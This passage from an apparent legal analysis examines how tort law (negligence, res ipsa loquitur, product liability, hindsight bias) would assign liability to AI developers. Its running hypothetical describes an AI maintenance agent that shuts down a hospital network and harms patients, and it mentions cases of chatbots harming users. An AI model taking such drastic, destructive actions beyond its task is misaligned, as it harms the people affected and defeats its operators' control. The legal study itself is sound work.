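Ramakrishnan's best American authority is a case about a diet drug. Catherine Lance took Redux for several months in 1997 and died of pulmonary hypertension in 2004. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug in 1996, and the packaging carried a prominent warning about that disease. Wyeth, the manufacturer, withdrew Redux in September 1997 after reports linking it to heart-valve disease. Lance's mother argued that nobody should have been taking the drug, whatever warning it carried. She did not claim that the warning was inadequate.

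Wyeth replied that a drug company could be liable only for impurities or poor warnings. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, four of the six Pennsylvania justices who decided the appeal disagreed. Saylor (2014), writing for them, described the manufacturer's duty as a continuum that runs from giving a warning, through giving a stronger one, to keeping the product off the market or withdrawing it. On this view, the duty of care covers the decision to sell. The court also said that Pennsylvania law did not always require proof of a safer design, and that a claimant might point to other existing treatments instead. The hospital's patients could similarly point to human technicians, or to an older agent with less power over the network.

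The ruling is narrower than the continuum suggests. A drug company breaches its duty if it knows or should know that a drug is "too harmful to be used by anyone". Few general-purpose models would meet that description. An agent that disables one hospital network after serving hundreds of other clients well is dangerous but still useful to someone. Claimants would need a court to extend the principle to products too dangerous for a particular use, such as running a hospital's systems. Saylor also acknowledged that the claim would be harder to judge if the drug were still approved and doctors still prescribed it. Most frontier models will probably still be on sale when a case over them reaches court.

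Lance also affected another diet-drug suit, which the same court told a lower court to reconsider a month later (Fair, 2014, *Pa. High Court's Design Ruling Revives Fen-Phen Suit*). Bexis (2014), a defence-side blogger, expected Lance to rank high among the year's worst decisions, and had already complained that claims like the one in Lance attacked the FDA's approval decisions. That objection has much less force for AI, since no comparable agency approves frontier models in the United States.

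The English authority is *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about cricket. In 1947, a batsman hit a ball almost 100 yards, out of the ground and into a road, where it struck Bessie Stone outside her house. Lord Porter counted six balls that had reached the road in 38 years. The House of Lords ruled for the cricket club because the chance of injury was too small to require a reasonable person to do more to prevent it. Lord Porter pointed out that if liability covered every conceivable accident, nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car.

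Ramakrishnan relies on a remark by Lord Reid, who considered the case borderline, according to The Daily Star's *Cricket in the Dock*. Lord Reid said that if a club cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all", and that the difficulty of reducing the risk should not count in the club's favour. On that reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a substantial risk by showing that nobody knew how to reduce it. But the remark did not decide the case, because the club won. English courts still follow the decision, which the High Court reaffirmed in November 2020, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021).

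Neither court ordered a defendant to pay for having released a product. The Pennsylvania court assumed that the mother's allegations were true and decided only that she could pursue them. It acknowledged that Wyeth might have taken sufficient care, and that the new information might have emerged only as patients used the drug. The cases are good evidence that courts can consider whether a product should have been released, but weak evidence that claimants will win.

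### How a judge could end the case early

A judge who doesn't want a jury to decide whether a model should exist can rule that the developer owed no duty of care for that decision. The American Law Institute's current restatement on physical harm supports this option. If a claimant says that merely manufacturing a product was negligent, the court may consider competing social concerns and the groups affected in deciding whether to rule out a duty. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this passage and says courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence, defer to social norms, or leave the policy to other branches of government.

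Courts have used this power in major cases. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty to take reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns. In Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that employers owed no duty to prevent workers from bringing Covid-19 home to their families. The infections were foreseeable, but the court thought liability would place too great a burden on businesses, courts and the community. A frontier developer could make much the same argument about a model that millions of people use.

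Courts have decided few claims over released models, so it is hard to estimate how often judges would accept this argument. The nearest precedent supports Weil. In Walters v. OpenAI, the judge refused to treat the release of ChatGPT as negligent merely because OpenAI knew it would make mistakes. But that case concerned a false statement that its only known reader did not believe. Ramakrishnan doubts that many courts would dismiss a suit over a model that encouraged a child to kill himself or stole someone's property, and the hospital accident is at least as serious.

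In its defense, a developer could also cite Ramakrishnan's suggestion, elsewhere in the same article, that judges may need to dismiss many claims early where liability would discourage the release of widely beneficial capabilities. That suggestion mainly concerns capabilities that criminals can misuse but defenders also need, such as finding security flaws. The developer would argue that an agent that repairs hospital software is widely beneficial too. The patients' best answer is that the agent itself caused the damage, with no criminal involved, and that the developer was responsible for keeping it under control.

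### Weighing a whole model against one accident

Even if the case reaches a jury, weighing the model's benefits against its risks is difficult. Wyeth argued that judges and juries lacked the "requisite knowledge, resources, or societal mandate" to decide whether a drug was worth having. The Pennsylvania court rejected this argument, partly because Wyeth had offered no evidence of what such suits cost the industry. But a jury in that case would have considered one drug with one main purpose. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and does thousands of other things, and the jury would hear about only one of its failures in detail.

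In the earlier hospital example, a human-approval step reduced the chance of the accident to 0.7 per cent, which leaves an expected loss of $14 million. If better tools arriving in six months would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent, waiting for them would reduce that expected loss by $10 million. But if holding back the whole model for six months would cost the developer and the public $500 million, the hospital accident alone cannot justify the delay. The patients would also need evidence that waiting would have avoided at least $490 million of other expected harm. They would have difficulty proving injuries to other people, even though those injuries are relevant: the benefits of release are counted across every use of the model, and the risks should be too.

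### Delay, staged release and narrower access

The patients would do better to propose a less drastic precaution than withholding the model entirely. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing the same model. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep the model on its own servers and log how people use it. The choice between them is easy to describe as a question of care. Under a negligence rule, a developer that picks the riskier way without an adequate reason may have to pay for the resulting harm.

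Delay is an easy precaution to suggest, but its benefit is often hard to prove. The patients must show that waiting would have prevented their injuries. If no better test would have been ready within six months, a six-month delay would only have postponed the accident. They would need evidence from that period showing that researchers were close to a solution, or that the developer could have found one itself.

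In a staged release, the developer first gives the agent to a few clients for whom a failure would do little harm, watches what happens, and then expands access. Developers have known about this approach since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps over about nine months because it worried about misuse. A small first stage may miss rare failures, however. If an agent fails with probability p on each action, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in a million actions, a trial of 100,000 actions has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and the trial would need about 700,000 actions to reach 50 per cent. A claimant normally has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, so she would have to show that a reasonable first stage would have been at least that large, that the failure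 was as common in low-stakes work as in hospitals, and that someone would have noticed it.

A claim that the developer should have narrowed access avoids most of these problems. If the developer had barred the agent from hospital networks, this accident could not have happened, so causation is simple to prove. Suppose the exclusion would have cost $4 million in lost business and lost benefits to hospitals. The exclusion would have removed an expected loss of $14 million, so omitting it was a breach. The jury can reach that conclusion without deciding whether the model as a whole was worth releasing.

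This answers much, though not all, of Weil's argument, because claimants can often name a limit on release even when nobody knows how to fix the model. If hospitals were the agent's main market, excluding them might sacrifice almost as much of its value as not releasing it. Preventing the agent from changing a network would also prevent it from maintaining one. In those cases, the patients are again objecting to the release itself, and a judge might rule that the developer owed no duty.

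### Pleading that nobody could have prevented the harm

Ramakrishnan thinks developers would be unwise to rely on Weil's point in court. A company that says it could not reduce the risk of egregious behaviour, but released the model anyway, comes close to admitting recklessness and could face punitive damages. Weil described the threshold to AXRP as "a pretty high bar", and whether a company meets it depends on what the company knew and did. A developer that took every worthwhile precaution against a 0.7 per cent chance has some evidence that it did not consciously disregard the risk.

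Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint about dangerously misaligned behaviour by pleading that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

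This is weaker evidence about Weil's theory than it might seem. The early lawsuits are largely about chatbots and distressed users, a known danger for which developers can point to many safeguards. More importantly, a developer can benefit from the fact that its model could not be made safe without arguing it in court. It can say that it took reasonable precautions and wait for the claimant to name another one. If she cannot, she loses, and the developer never has to tell a jury that it released something it could not control.

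### What the dispute means for Cases 1 and 2

If the developer in Case 2 has taken every other worthwhile precaution, the outcome depends on which professor is right. If courts behave as Weil predicts, the judge will rule out any challenge to the release, and the hospital and its patients will bear the $2 billion loss. If Ramakrishnan is right, a jury will decide whether a reasonable developer would have released the agent despite a documented type of failure that it could not test for. The jury might still decide that the benefits justified the risk, in which case the patients would lose. In Cases 3 and 4, the patients do not need to challenge the release because they can point to the missing test or warning.

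Case 1 is harder for both authors because nobody knew this type of failure was possible. Ramakrishnan's theory covers behaviour that science cannot predict, but only where the residual risk is substantial. The patients could argue that every frontier developer knows its models sometimes do harmful things that nobody expected. A jury would then have to judge the size of a risk that nobody had described. Lance would not help the patients much, since Saylor required that the company knew or should have known of the danger.

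The patients would probably lose Case 1, as Weil's account of negligence predicts, but mainly because the failure was unforeseeable, not because courts ignore choices about activity. Weil's preferred rule of strict liability would not clearly help them either, because he would apply it only to foreseeable harms that arise from the activity's dangerous nature. Under either theory, the patients would have to persuade the court to describe the danger broadly. If they succeeded, they could also bring an ordinary negligence claim over the agent's wide permissions, without challenging the release.

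## Proving fault after the harm has happened

The four versions of the hospital accident differ in what the developer knew and did before the release, but the patients know only that an agent disabled the network and that they were injured. From outside the company, they cannot tell whether nobody could have anticipated the failure or the developer found it in testing and kept quiet about it.

In an American lawsuit, the patients' lawyers learn most of the rest through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. They then must meet two burdens. The burden of production requires them to present enough evidence on each element for a reasonable jury to find in their favour. If they don't, the judge ends the case. The burden of persuasion requires them to convince the jury that each element is more likely true than not.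 Courts have several rules that lighten one of these burdens or move it to the defendant.

### Res ipsa loquitur

In Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of a Liverpool warehouse and injured a man in the street. He could not say what anyone had done wrong, but the court let his claim succeed because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and because the warehouse owner was better placed to explain what had happened. Lawyers call this reasoning res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

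A court that applies the doctrine asks whether accidents of this kind usually result from negligence, and whether the negligence was probably the defendant's. If the answer to both is yes, the jury may infer a breach without knowing what the careless act was. The defendant can still offer another explanation, and in most American states the jury is free to accept it.

American law has two versions of the second step, and Ramakrishnan thinks only one is much use for AI. The traditional version requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers controls the model whether or not the developer was careful, so control is poor evidence of fault. The American Law Institute's 2010 restatement instead requires that the accident be of a type that ordinarily happens because a class of actors that includes the defendant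 was negligent. This suits AI better, but trial judges would still need guidance on which kinds of model behaviour qualify. Jurors have enough experience of barrels to know why they fall, but few jurors, and perhaps few engineers, know how often an agent disables a network because its developer was careless.

### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes defining the qualifying behaviour in advance. Product liability law in many states already has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from a product's plainly faulty behaviour. He would have courts create a similar doctrine for negligence.

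He suggests two possible triggers, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent would and its conduct would be a serious and injurious legal wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a human did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or third parties. The hospital accident fits the second trigger more easily, because hardly anyone would dispute that hospitals expect maintenance software to leave the network running. The first is harder to apply. A technician who shut down a hospital network on purpose would commit a crime, but one who did it by mistake usually would not, and lawyers could argue at length about which technician the agent resembled.

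The doctrine could take a weaker or a stronger form. In the weaker form, proof of the malfunction meets the claimant's burden of production on breach. Her case then reaches the jury, which may find for her even if she offers no expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. In the stronger form, the judge tells the jury to find a breach unless the developer proves that it probably took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan mainly proposes the weaker form. Neither form is strict liability, since a developer that proves it was careful will win. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that a California law, AB 316, already stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomous operation, by itself, as a defence.

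Ramakrishnan justifies the inference by saying that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either left out a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. These are Cases 3 and 4. In Case 2, no test could have found the failure, so neither explanation has to be true.

The strength of the inference depends on how many developers are careful and how much their care reduces the risk. In the earlier example, a $10 million test cut the chance of the accident from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. If half of all developers skip that test, about 71 per cent of such accidents will involve a developer that skipped it, and a jury that infers carelessness will usually be right. If only one developer in ten skips it, the share drops to about 22 per cent, and most of the developers that face the inference will have been careful.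 In Case 2 there is no test to skip. As far as testing is concerned, careful and careless developers would have this accident equally often, so the accident is not evidence that the defendant was careless.

Under the weaker form, the careful developer in Case 2 has a reasonable chance of winning, because it can show the jury that no test existed and describe what it did instead. Jurors may still infer fault because the injuries are terrible. The stronger form is much harder on this developer, which would have to prove that it took every worthwhile precaution and would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. A careful company with poor records could have to pay for residual risk, as it would under strict liability. The weaker form therefore seems better, at least until courts have seen enough of these accidents to know what usually causes them.

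Ramakrishnan accepts that even his version brings negligence somewhat closer to strict liability. He also accepts that claimants who can win by proving a malfunction have less reason to search the developer's files, and that lawsuits have often exposed dangerous corporate conduct through such searches. He replies that it is wrong to make someone with a good claim spend more money proving it for everyone else's benefit. He also expects claimants to keep searching because evidence of bad conduct raises damages, and he notes that the Raine family's complaint already alleges that OpenAI rushed its safety testing.

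### Connecting the breach to the injury

Even after proving a breach, the patients have to connect it to their injuries. If the developer skipped a test, they must show that the test would have found the failure and that the developer would then have fixed the agent or held it back. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks this requirement will often defeat claims, because AI models are so opaque that nobody can trace the path from a missing test to a particular harmful act. Weil treats this as a reason for strict liability.

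Opacity alone is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Ramakrishnan observes that courts decide cases about human error without understanding the brain, and that they judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates. The patients could use similar evidence. If a precaution lowers the chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁, and never causes accidents itself, it would have prevented a share (p₀ − p₁)/p₀ of the accidents that happen without it. In the hospital example, that share is 60 per cent for the first test, which is enough to show that the test would probably have prevented this accident. The second test would have cut the chance from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent, preventing exactly half of the remaining accidents, which is just short of "more likely than not".

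In the Case 2 example, the human-approval step would have been worth its cost, but it would have lowered the chance of the accident only from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, preventing 30 per cent of such accidents. On those figures alone, the patients would prove a breach but lose on causation.

Evidence about the particular accident can change this. If the agent's log contains a single command to shut down the network, and the hospital's technicians testify that they would have refused to approve it, an approval step would almost certainly have prevented the accident. Without such evidence, courts sometimes relax the ordinary rule.

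In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The proper dose might also have caused the disease, so it was hard to show that the excess was to blame. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. On this reasoning, the patients could win on the missing approval step despite the 30 per cent figure, since such steps exist to stop agents from doing drastic things. Ramakrishnan warns that Calabresi's wording may be unusually generous to claimants, though he finds milder versions of the same leniency throughout negligence law. In Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers (1962), a captain did not go back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had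 not been seen for more than five hours. The shipowner had to pay in full, although a search might well have failed.

Another relaxation, the heeding presumption, applies to missing warnings. It is nearly impossible to prove what someone would have done with a warning they never received, so many courts presume that they would have followed it. This would help the patients in Case 4, because the court could presume that the client would have kept the agent away from the hospital's network if the developer had told it about the failed test. The European Union's new product liability directive also contains presumptions to help claimants with proof.

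These rules resolve doubts in the claimant's favour, but they cannot overcome clear evidence against her. If everyone agrees that no existing test would have found the failure, as in Case 2, she cannot use any of these rules to establish that the lack of testing caused her injury.

### Judging the risk once the accident has happened

Jurors must judge a developer on what was known at the time, but this is hard to do once they know how things turned out. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

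Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this on a negligence claim. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates watch slides and listen to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice and debris could lodge under the bridge and flood the riverbank unless an operator raised it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million in damage. Under Hand's formula, the city should therefore hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent.

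One group heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. A second group heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial, in which the city had not hired anyone, the river had flooded in the first winter, and a bakery was suing for the damage. The judge told this group to use only the information available when the city made its decision. In the planning group, 6 of 25 people (24 per cent) thought the operator was worth hiring, but in the trial group, 15 of 26 (58 per cent) found the city liable for not hiring one.

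The figures are less precise than they look. The participants were students who decided alone, and the researchers did not tell the trial group that the claimant had the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the difference. A planning hearing may also put people in a different frame of mind from a trial. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies of hindsight bias, by Rebecca Guilbault and three colleagues, found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect in the flood experiment was roughly 0.8 standard deviations, but there were so few participants that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4. An effect of average size would have raised 24 per cent to about 39 per cent, a serious distortion that still falls short of a majority.

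Some of what looks like bias may be sound reasoning. *Hindsight Evidence*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for having no consistent way to decide when an outcome is legitimate evidence of the earlier risk. Suppose the city's engineers think there is a 60 per cent chance that the true flood risk is 5 per cent a year and a 40 per cent chance that it is 15 per cent. Their average estimate is 9 per cent, which is too low to justify hiring the operator. If a flood comes in the first winter, they should raise that estimate to nearly 12 per cent. The flood is evidence that the risk was high, but negligence depends on whether the city should have known this beforehand, which the flood does not show.

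Nobody has found a reliable way to correct hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The instruction made almost no difference, and 14 of 25 (56 per cent) still found the city liable. Earlier experiments had reduced the bias by making people write down reasons why other outcomes could have occurred, which takes more effort than hearing an instruction. Conklin (2022) is more optimistic in *I Knew It All Along*, calling the effectiveness of a pre-jury instruction "promising".

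A more drastic remedy is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear about the injuries. Kamin and Rachlinski cite two studies suggesting that split trials may reduce findings of liability. But jurors can hardly avoid learning that there was an accident, since otherwise there would be no trial. In the hospital case, splitting the trial could keep jurors from hearing about the patients' suffering in the first stage, but they would still learn that the network had failed.

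Replacing the jury with a judge might not reduce hindsight bias much. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, cites at least two studies that found the bias in professional judges, and others that found groups somewhat less prone to it than individuals. A deliberating jury may therefore do about as well as a judge alone.

### How jurors react to a company that weighed the risk

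A developer might hope to counter hindsight by producing the analysis it made before release. Experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi suggest that this can backfire. In the first, reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he surveyed almost 500 adults eligible for jury service about a fatal car accident. The carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, but had decided not to. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

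The versions differed in how the company had made its decision. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002) added more versions in a second experiment, and Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) brings the results together.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the court award | about the same | $3.5 million |
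| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | no lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved other safety features | 76% | $1 million |

The third company had followed Hand's formula. It valued ten lives at $3 million each, the federal car-safety regulator's figure at the time, for a total of $30 million, and declined to spend $40 million to save them. The median award against it was the highest of all. Viscusi attributes this to jurors treating the $3 million figure as a starting point that they felt they had to exceed. The last version is more encouraging for defendants, because explaining the purpose of risk analysis brought the award back down to the level for no analysis.

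Real verdicts show a similar pattern. Ford's engineers wrote a memo comparing the cost of preventing fuel fires in rollovers with the value of the lives this would save, at $200,000 per death. The claimants used the memo against Ford in the Pinto case of the 1970s, although that case concerned a rear-end collision. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later reduced to $3.5 million. Jurors interviewed after a Georgia trial over a fire in a General Motors truck kept saying of the company that "they knew" about the risk.

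MacCoun points out that all of Viscusi's participants knew about the accident, so hindsight bias cannot explain why they treated the companies differently. Many people may object to a company that puts a monetary value on lives and then decides not to spend that much to save them. If so, a better-worded instruction about hindsight would not change their minds.

The experiments exaggerate the danger in some respects. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) criticises a wider programme of mock-jury research, largely funded by the oil company Exxon, in which Viscusi took part. In one experiment from that programme, the whole trial was 13 sentences long, and only two gave the defendant's side. Actual punitive awards are uncommon. Florida's courts averaged about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7 per cent were in product liability cases. Viscusi also told his participants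 that the company had changed its design after the case, which real jurors would not usually hear.

None of these experiments involved AI, so they cannot show how large either effect would be in the trial of a frontier developer. Jurors may know less about model testing than about bridges and cars, and could defer to experts more or distrust them more. Developers have particular reason to worry about Viscusi's finding, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, that mock jurors made their largest errors in applying negligence rules to accidents that, like the hospital accident, were unlikely but caused large losses.

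### What a developer's records can prove

Records from before the release are the best evidence of what the developer knew, and often the only way to tell the four cases apart. In Case 4, the evaluation log contains a failed run dated before the release. In Case 3, the log has no such run, but there may be messages in which one person proposed the test and another rejected it. Cases 1 and 2 are harder to tell apart using the developer's files, because they differ in what researchers had already published.

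A dated risk decision is most useful if it gives the estimated chance of harm, the reasons for that estimate, the precautions the company considered, and why it rejected some of them. It helps jurors see the choice as it looked at the time, when the accident was one of many possible outcomes. Viscusi's last version suggests including cases where the same process led the company to spend money or delay a release. A safety case can serve the same purpose if it discusses the failures found in testing. If it leaves them out, the patients' lawyers will use the evaluation logs to show the omission.

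The same records can hurt a careful developer. Suppose the developer in Case 2 wrote a memo before the release saying that researchers had described this type of failure and that it had no way to test for it. The memo is honest, and it proves that the developer foresaw the danger. Jurors may react as the Georgia jurors did. The developer is best protected if the memo also says what the company did about the danger, such as limiting what the agent could switch off. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's safety records can be both proof of diligence and evidence that it knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages, and this may make companies less willing to test.

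Two recent proposals would use evidence from the AI system itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts treat a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. This is a reasonable starting point, but a model with excellent filters against weapons questions may have no safeguard against disabling a network. Yao would rely mainly on the interaction log, a step-by-step record of what the user asked for and what the agent did, to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. Yao would also make keeping such logs part of the developer's duty of care. In the hospital accident, the log could settle whether an approval step would have stopped the agent.

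If a company destroys electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and does so to deprive the other side of them, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. That rule does not cover a developer that never recorded its agent's actions. A duty to keep logs, like the one Yao proposes, would fill this gap.

### Repairs made after the accident

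After the accident, the developer will probably fix the agent, perhaps by adding the approval step it had left out. A juror could see this as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow in some form, bars claimants from using later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect. The main reason is that companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

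The rule has exceptions that matter for AI. If the developer claims that a precaution was not feasible, the patients can show that it adopted the precaution a month later. The developer in Case 2 should therefore be careful about claiming that no test was possible if it builds one soon after the accident. It can still argue that the test depends on research that did not exist when it released the agent, and dated records would help prove that.

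The rule also covers only measures the developer took after the injury. Developers update their models often, so a developer may well have corrected a fault for some clients before the same fault injured somebody else. The patients could use that earlier correction as evidence. Many courts also admit a company's internal investigation of an accident, reasoning that an investigation is not itself a safety measure.

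### The shortage of independent experts

The patients need an expert to explain this evidence to the jury, and they may struggle to find one. Most people who understand frontier models well work for the developers or used to. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of these companies founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and that some of these founders probably still own shares in their old employers. The organisations also depend on developers for access to models, which gives their staff a reason not to testify against the developers. University researchers have their own incentives to stay on good terms with the industry.

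This shortage of experts is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for the malfunction doctrine, because a claimant who can prove a malfunction reaches the jury without an expert on breach. She may still lose, since the developer will call its own experts to explain why its precautions were reasonable. If no one rebuts them, the jury may well believe them, as the judge in Walters v. OpenAI believed OpenAI's unrebutted expert. Federal judges can appoint neutral experts but seldom do, and in a case about a frontier model they would have to choose from the same small group.

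## Defective products and the state of the art in American law

The patients would need much less of this evidence under product liability, which depends on whether the agent was defective rather than how careful its developer was. The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), and the American Law Institute soon wrote it into section 402A of its second restatement of torts, which holds a seller liable for a defective product even if the seller exercised "all possible care".

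Read literally, the rule treats good-faith failures the same as careless ones. But courts have softened it by defining "defective" in ways that often depend on what the maker could have known or done differently.

### Three kinds of defect

The Institute's 1998 restatement on product liability, which many states follow at least in part, recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hairline crack does. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and not using that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if the lack of reasonable instructions or warnings made it not reasonably safe.

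Foreseeability is part of the definitions of design and warning defects but not of manufacturing defects. A bottler is liable for a cracked bottle even if no inspection could have found the crack. Claimants against AI developers therefore have a reason to call a harmful output a manufacturing defect. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes St. Clair v. X.AI, a federal suit in New York over a chatbot that allegedly turned photographs of a woman into sexually explicit images. Her complaint alleges design, warning and manufacturing defects, as well as negligence.

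The hospital's patients could argue that the developer intended the agent to keep networks running, so an agent that shuts one down departs from its intended design. But the developer shipped exactly the weights it meant to ship, and every client's copy has the same flaw, which is typical of a design defect. A corrupted copy of the weights, or an unfinished version that an engineer installed by mistake, would be a better example of a manufacturing defect. If courts accepted the patients' argument, nearly any unwanted behaviour would count as a manufacturing defect, and developers would be strictly liable for residual risk. Courts will probably hesitate to go that far without legislation.

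### Two tests for a bad design

The Restatement's alternative-design test is close to the negligence test. The claimant names a change and compares its cost with the harm it would have prevented, much as she would under Hand's formula. An approval step that costs $3 million and prevents $6 million in expected losses is worth adding under either rule. The main difference is that she does not have to prove anyone at the company behaved carelessly.

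Under the older consumer-expectations test, which comes from section 402A, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimant does not need to propose an alternative design, so a product can fail the test even if nobody could have made it safer. Suppose every maintenance agent on the market shuts down a client's network once in 100,000 jobs, and no known technique lowers that rate. A claimant will lose if the law requires proof of a better design, but will probably win if it is enough to show that buyers expect such agents to leave the network running.

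It is uncertain how often courts would apply this test to AI. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience, such as a car exploding while idling at a stoplight. A network shutting down during routine maintenance might qualify, but a subtle error in medical advice probably would not.

The test also fits bystanders badly, because they may have no expectations about a product they never bought. Ramakrishnan cites Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998), in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim over fertiliser that a criminal had made into a bomb. The victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The hospital's patients are in a better position, since the agent's buyer would have been as surprised as they were. But once everyone knows that agents sometimes disable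 networks, ordinary buyers may come to expect it, and the test would then protect people less as such failures became more familiar.

California lets claimants prove a design defect using either consumer expectations or a comparison of risks and benefits. Under the second test, the state's standard jury instruction requires the claimant to prove only that the defendant made or distributed the product, that she was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible, but the claimant does not automatically lose if she cannot describe one. This considerably helps someone suing over an opaque model.

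### Dangers that nobody could have known about

Lawyers use "state of the art" to mean either the best scientific knowledge at a given date or the safest feasible design. Beshada v. Johns-Manville (1982) concerned knowledge. Workers with asbestos diseases, and the families of workers who had died, sued manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger. The manufacturers wanted to argue that nobody could have known of it when they sold the asbestos. The New Jersey Supreme Court disallowed this defence and treated the manufacturers as if they had known.

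The court gave three reasons. Manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices. Liability for unknown dangers would encourage safety research, since an industry's knowledge depends partly on how much it spends on research. And a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would be expensive and confusing. The second reason is especially strong for frontier AI, because a handful of developers control access to the models that researchers would need to study.

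The same court largely retreated from Beshada two years later in Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a small child. The court held that a drug company had to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and it limited Beshada to its own facts. But it kept an advantage for claimants by requiring the manufacturer to prove that the information was not available. It also held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in the field and said that they might have to warn about dangers they discovered after the sale.

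The choice between the two approaches can change the result of a cost comparison. Suppose a sensible engineer, before the release, would have put the chance of the hospital accident at 1 in 100,000 because nobody had seen anything like it. With an expected loss of only $20,000, a $3 million approval step would have looked unjustifiable. If investigators later find that the true chance was 1 per cent, the same step would have saved $6 million. A court following Feldman would use the earlier estimate, while a court that extended Beshada's reasoning to design would use the later one, and a developer that had acted sensibly on everything known at the time would still lose.

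Most states now require that the danger was knowable. California's highest court took that position in a 1991 asbestos case, while Montana's refused the defence in a 1997 case about a herbicide. For designs, New Jersey went further with a 1987 statute under which a manufacturer is generally not liable if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control. The statute excludes some egregiously unsafe products from this protection, but only if they have little or no usefulness, and few frontier models would meet that condition.

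### Unavoidably unsafe products

Comment k to section 402A covers products that nobody can make safe for their ordinary use but that are still worth having. Its example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injuries but protected people from a fatal disease. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. The comment extends this treatment to new and experimental drugs whose safety nobody has had time to establish, if the available experience justifies selling them.

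A developer might well think its model fits that description, especially if the model had a known failure rate that no technique could reduce. But the comparison has several problems. A person who takes a vaccine usually gets the benefit as well as the risk, and has a doctor to advise her. The hospital's patients did not choose the agent, and a warning to the client might never reach them. Even if a model's failure rate cannot be reduced, the developer may be able to reduce the accident rate by restricting which systems an agent is allowed to switch off. A vaccine's maker has no such control over what the vaccine does inside the body.

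Drugs also go through an independent review. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) uses medical product regulation as a model for AI and notes that the Food and Drug Administration requires three phases of clinical trials before it approves a drug. She wants AI to be subject to both product liability and a regulator. If courts applied comment k to frontier models today, they would have to rely largely on developers' own evidence that the benefits justified the risks.

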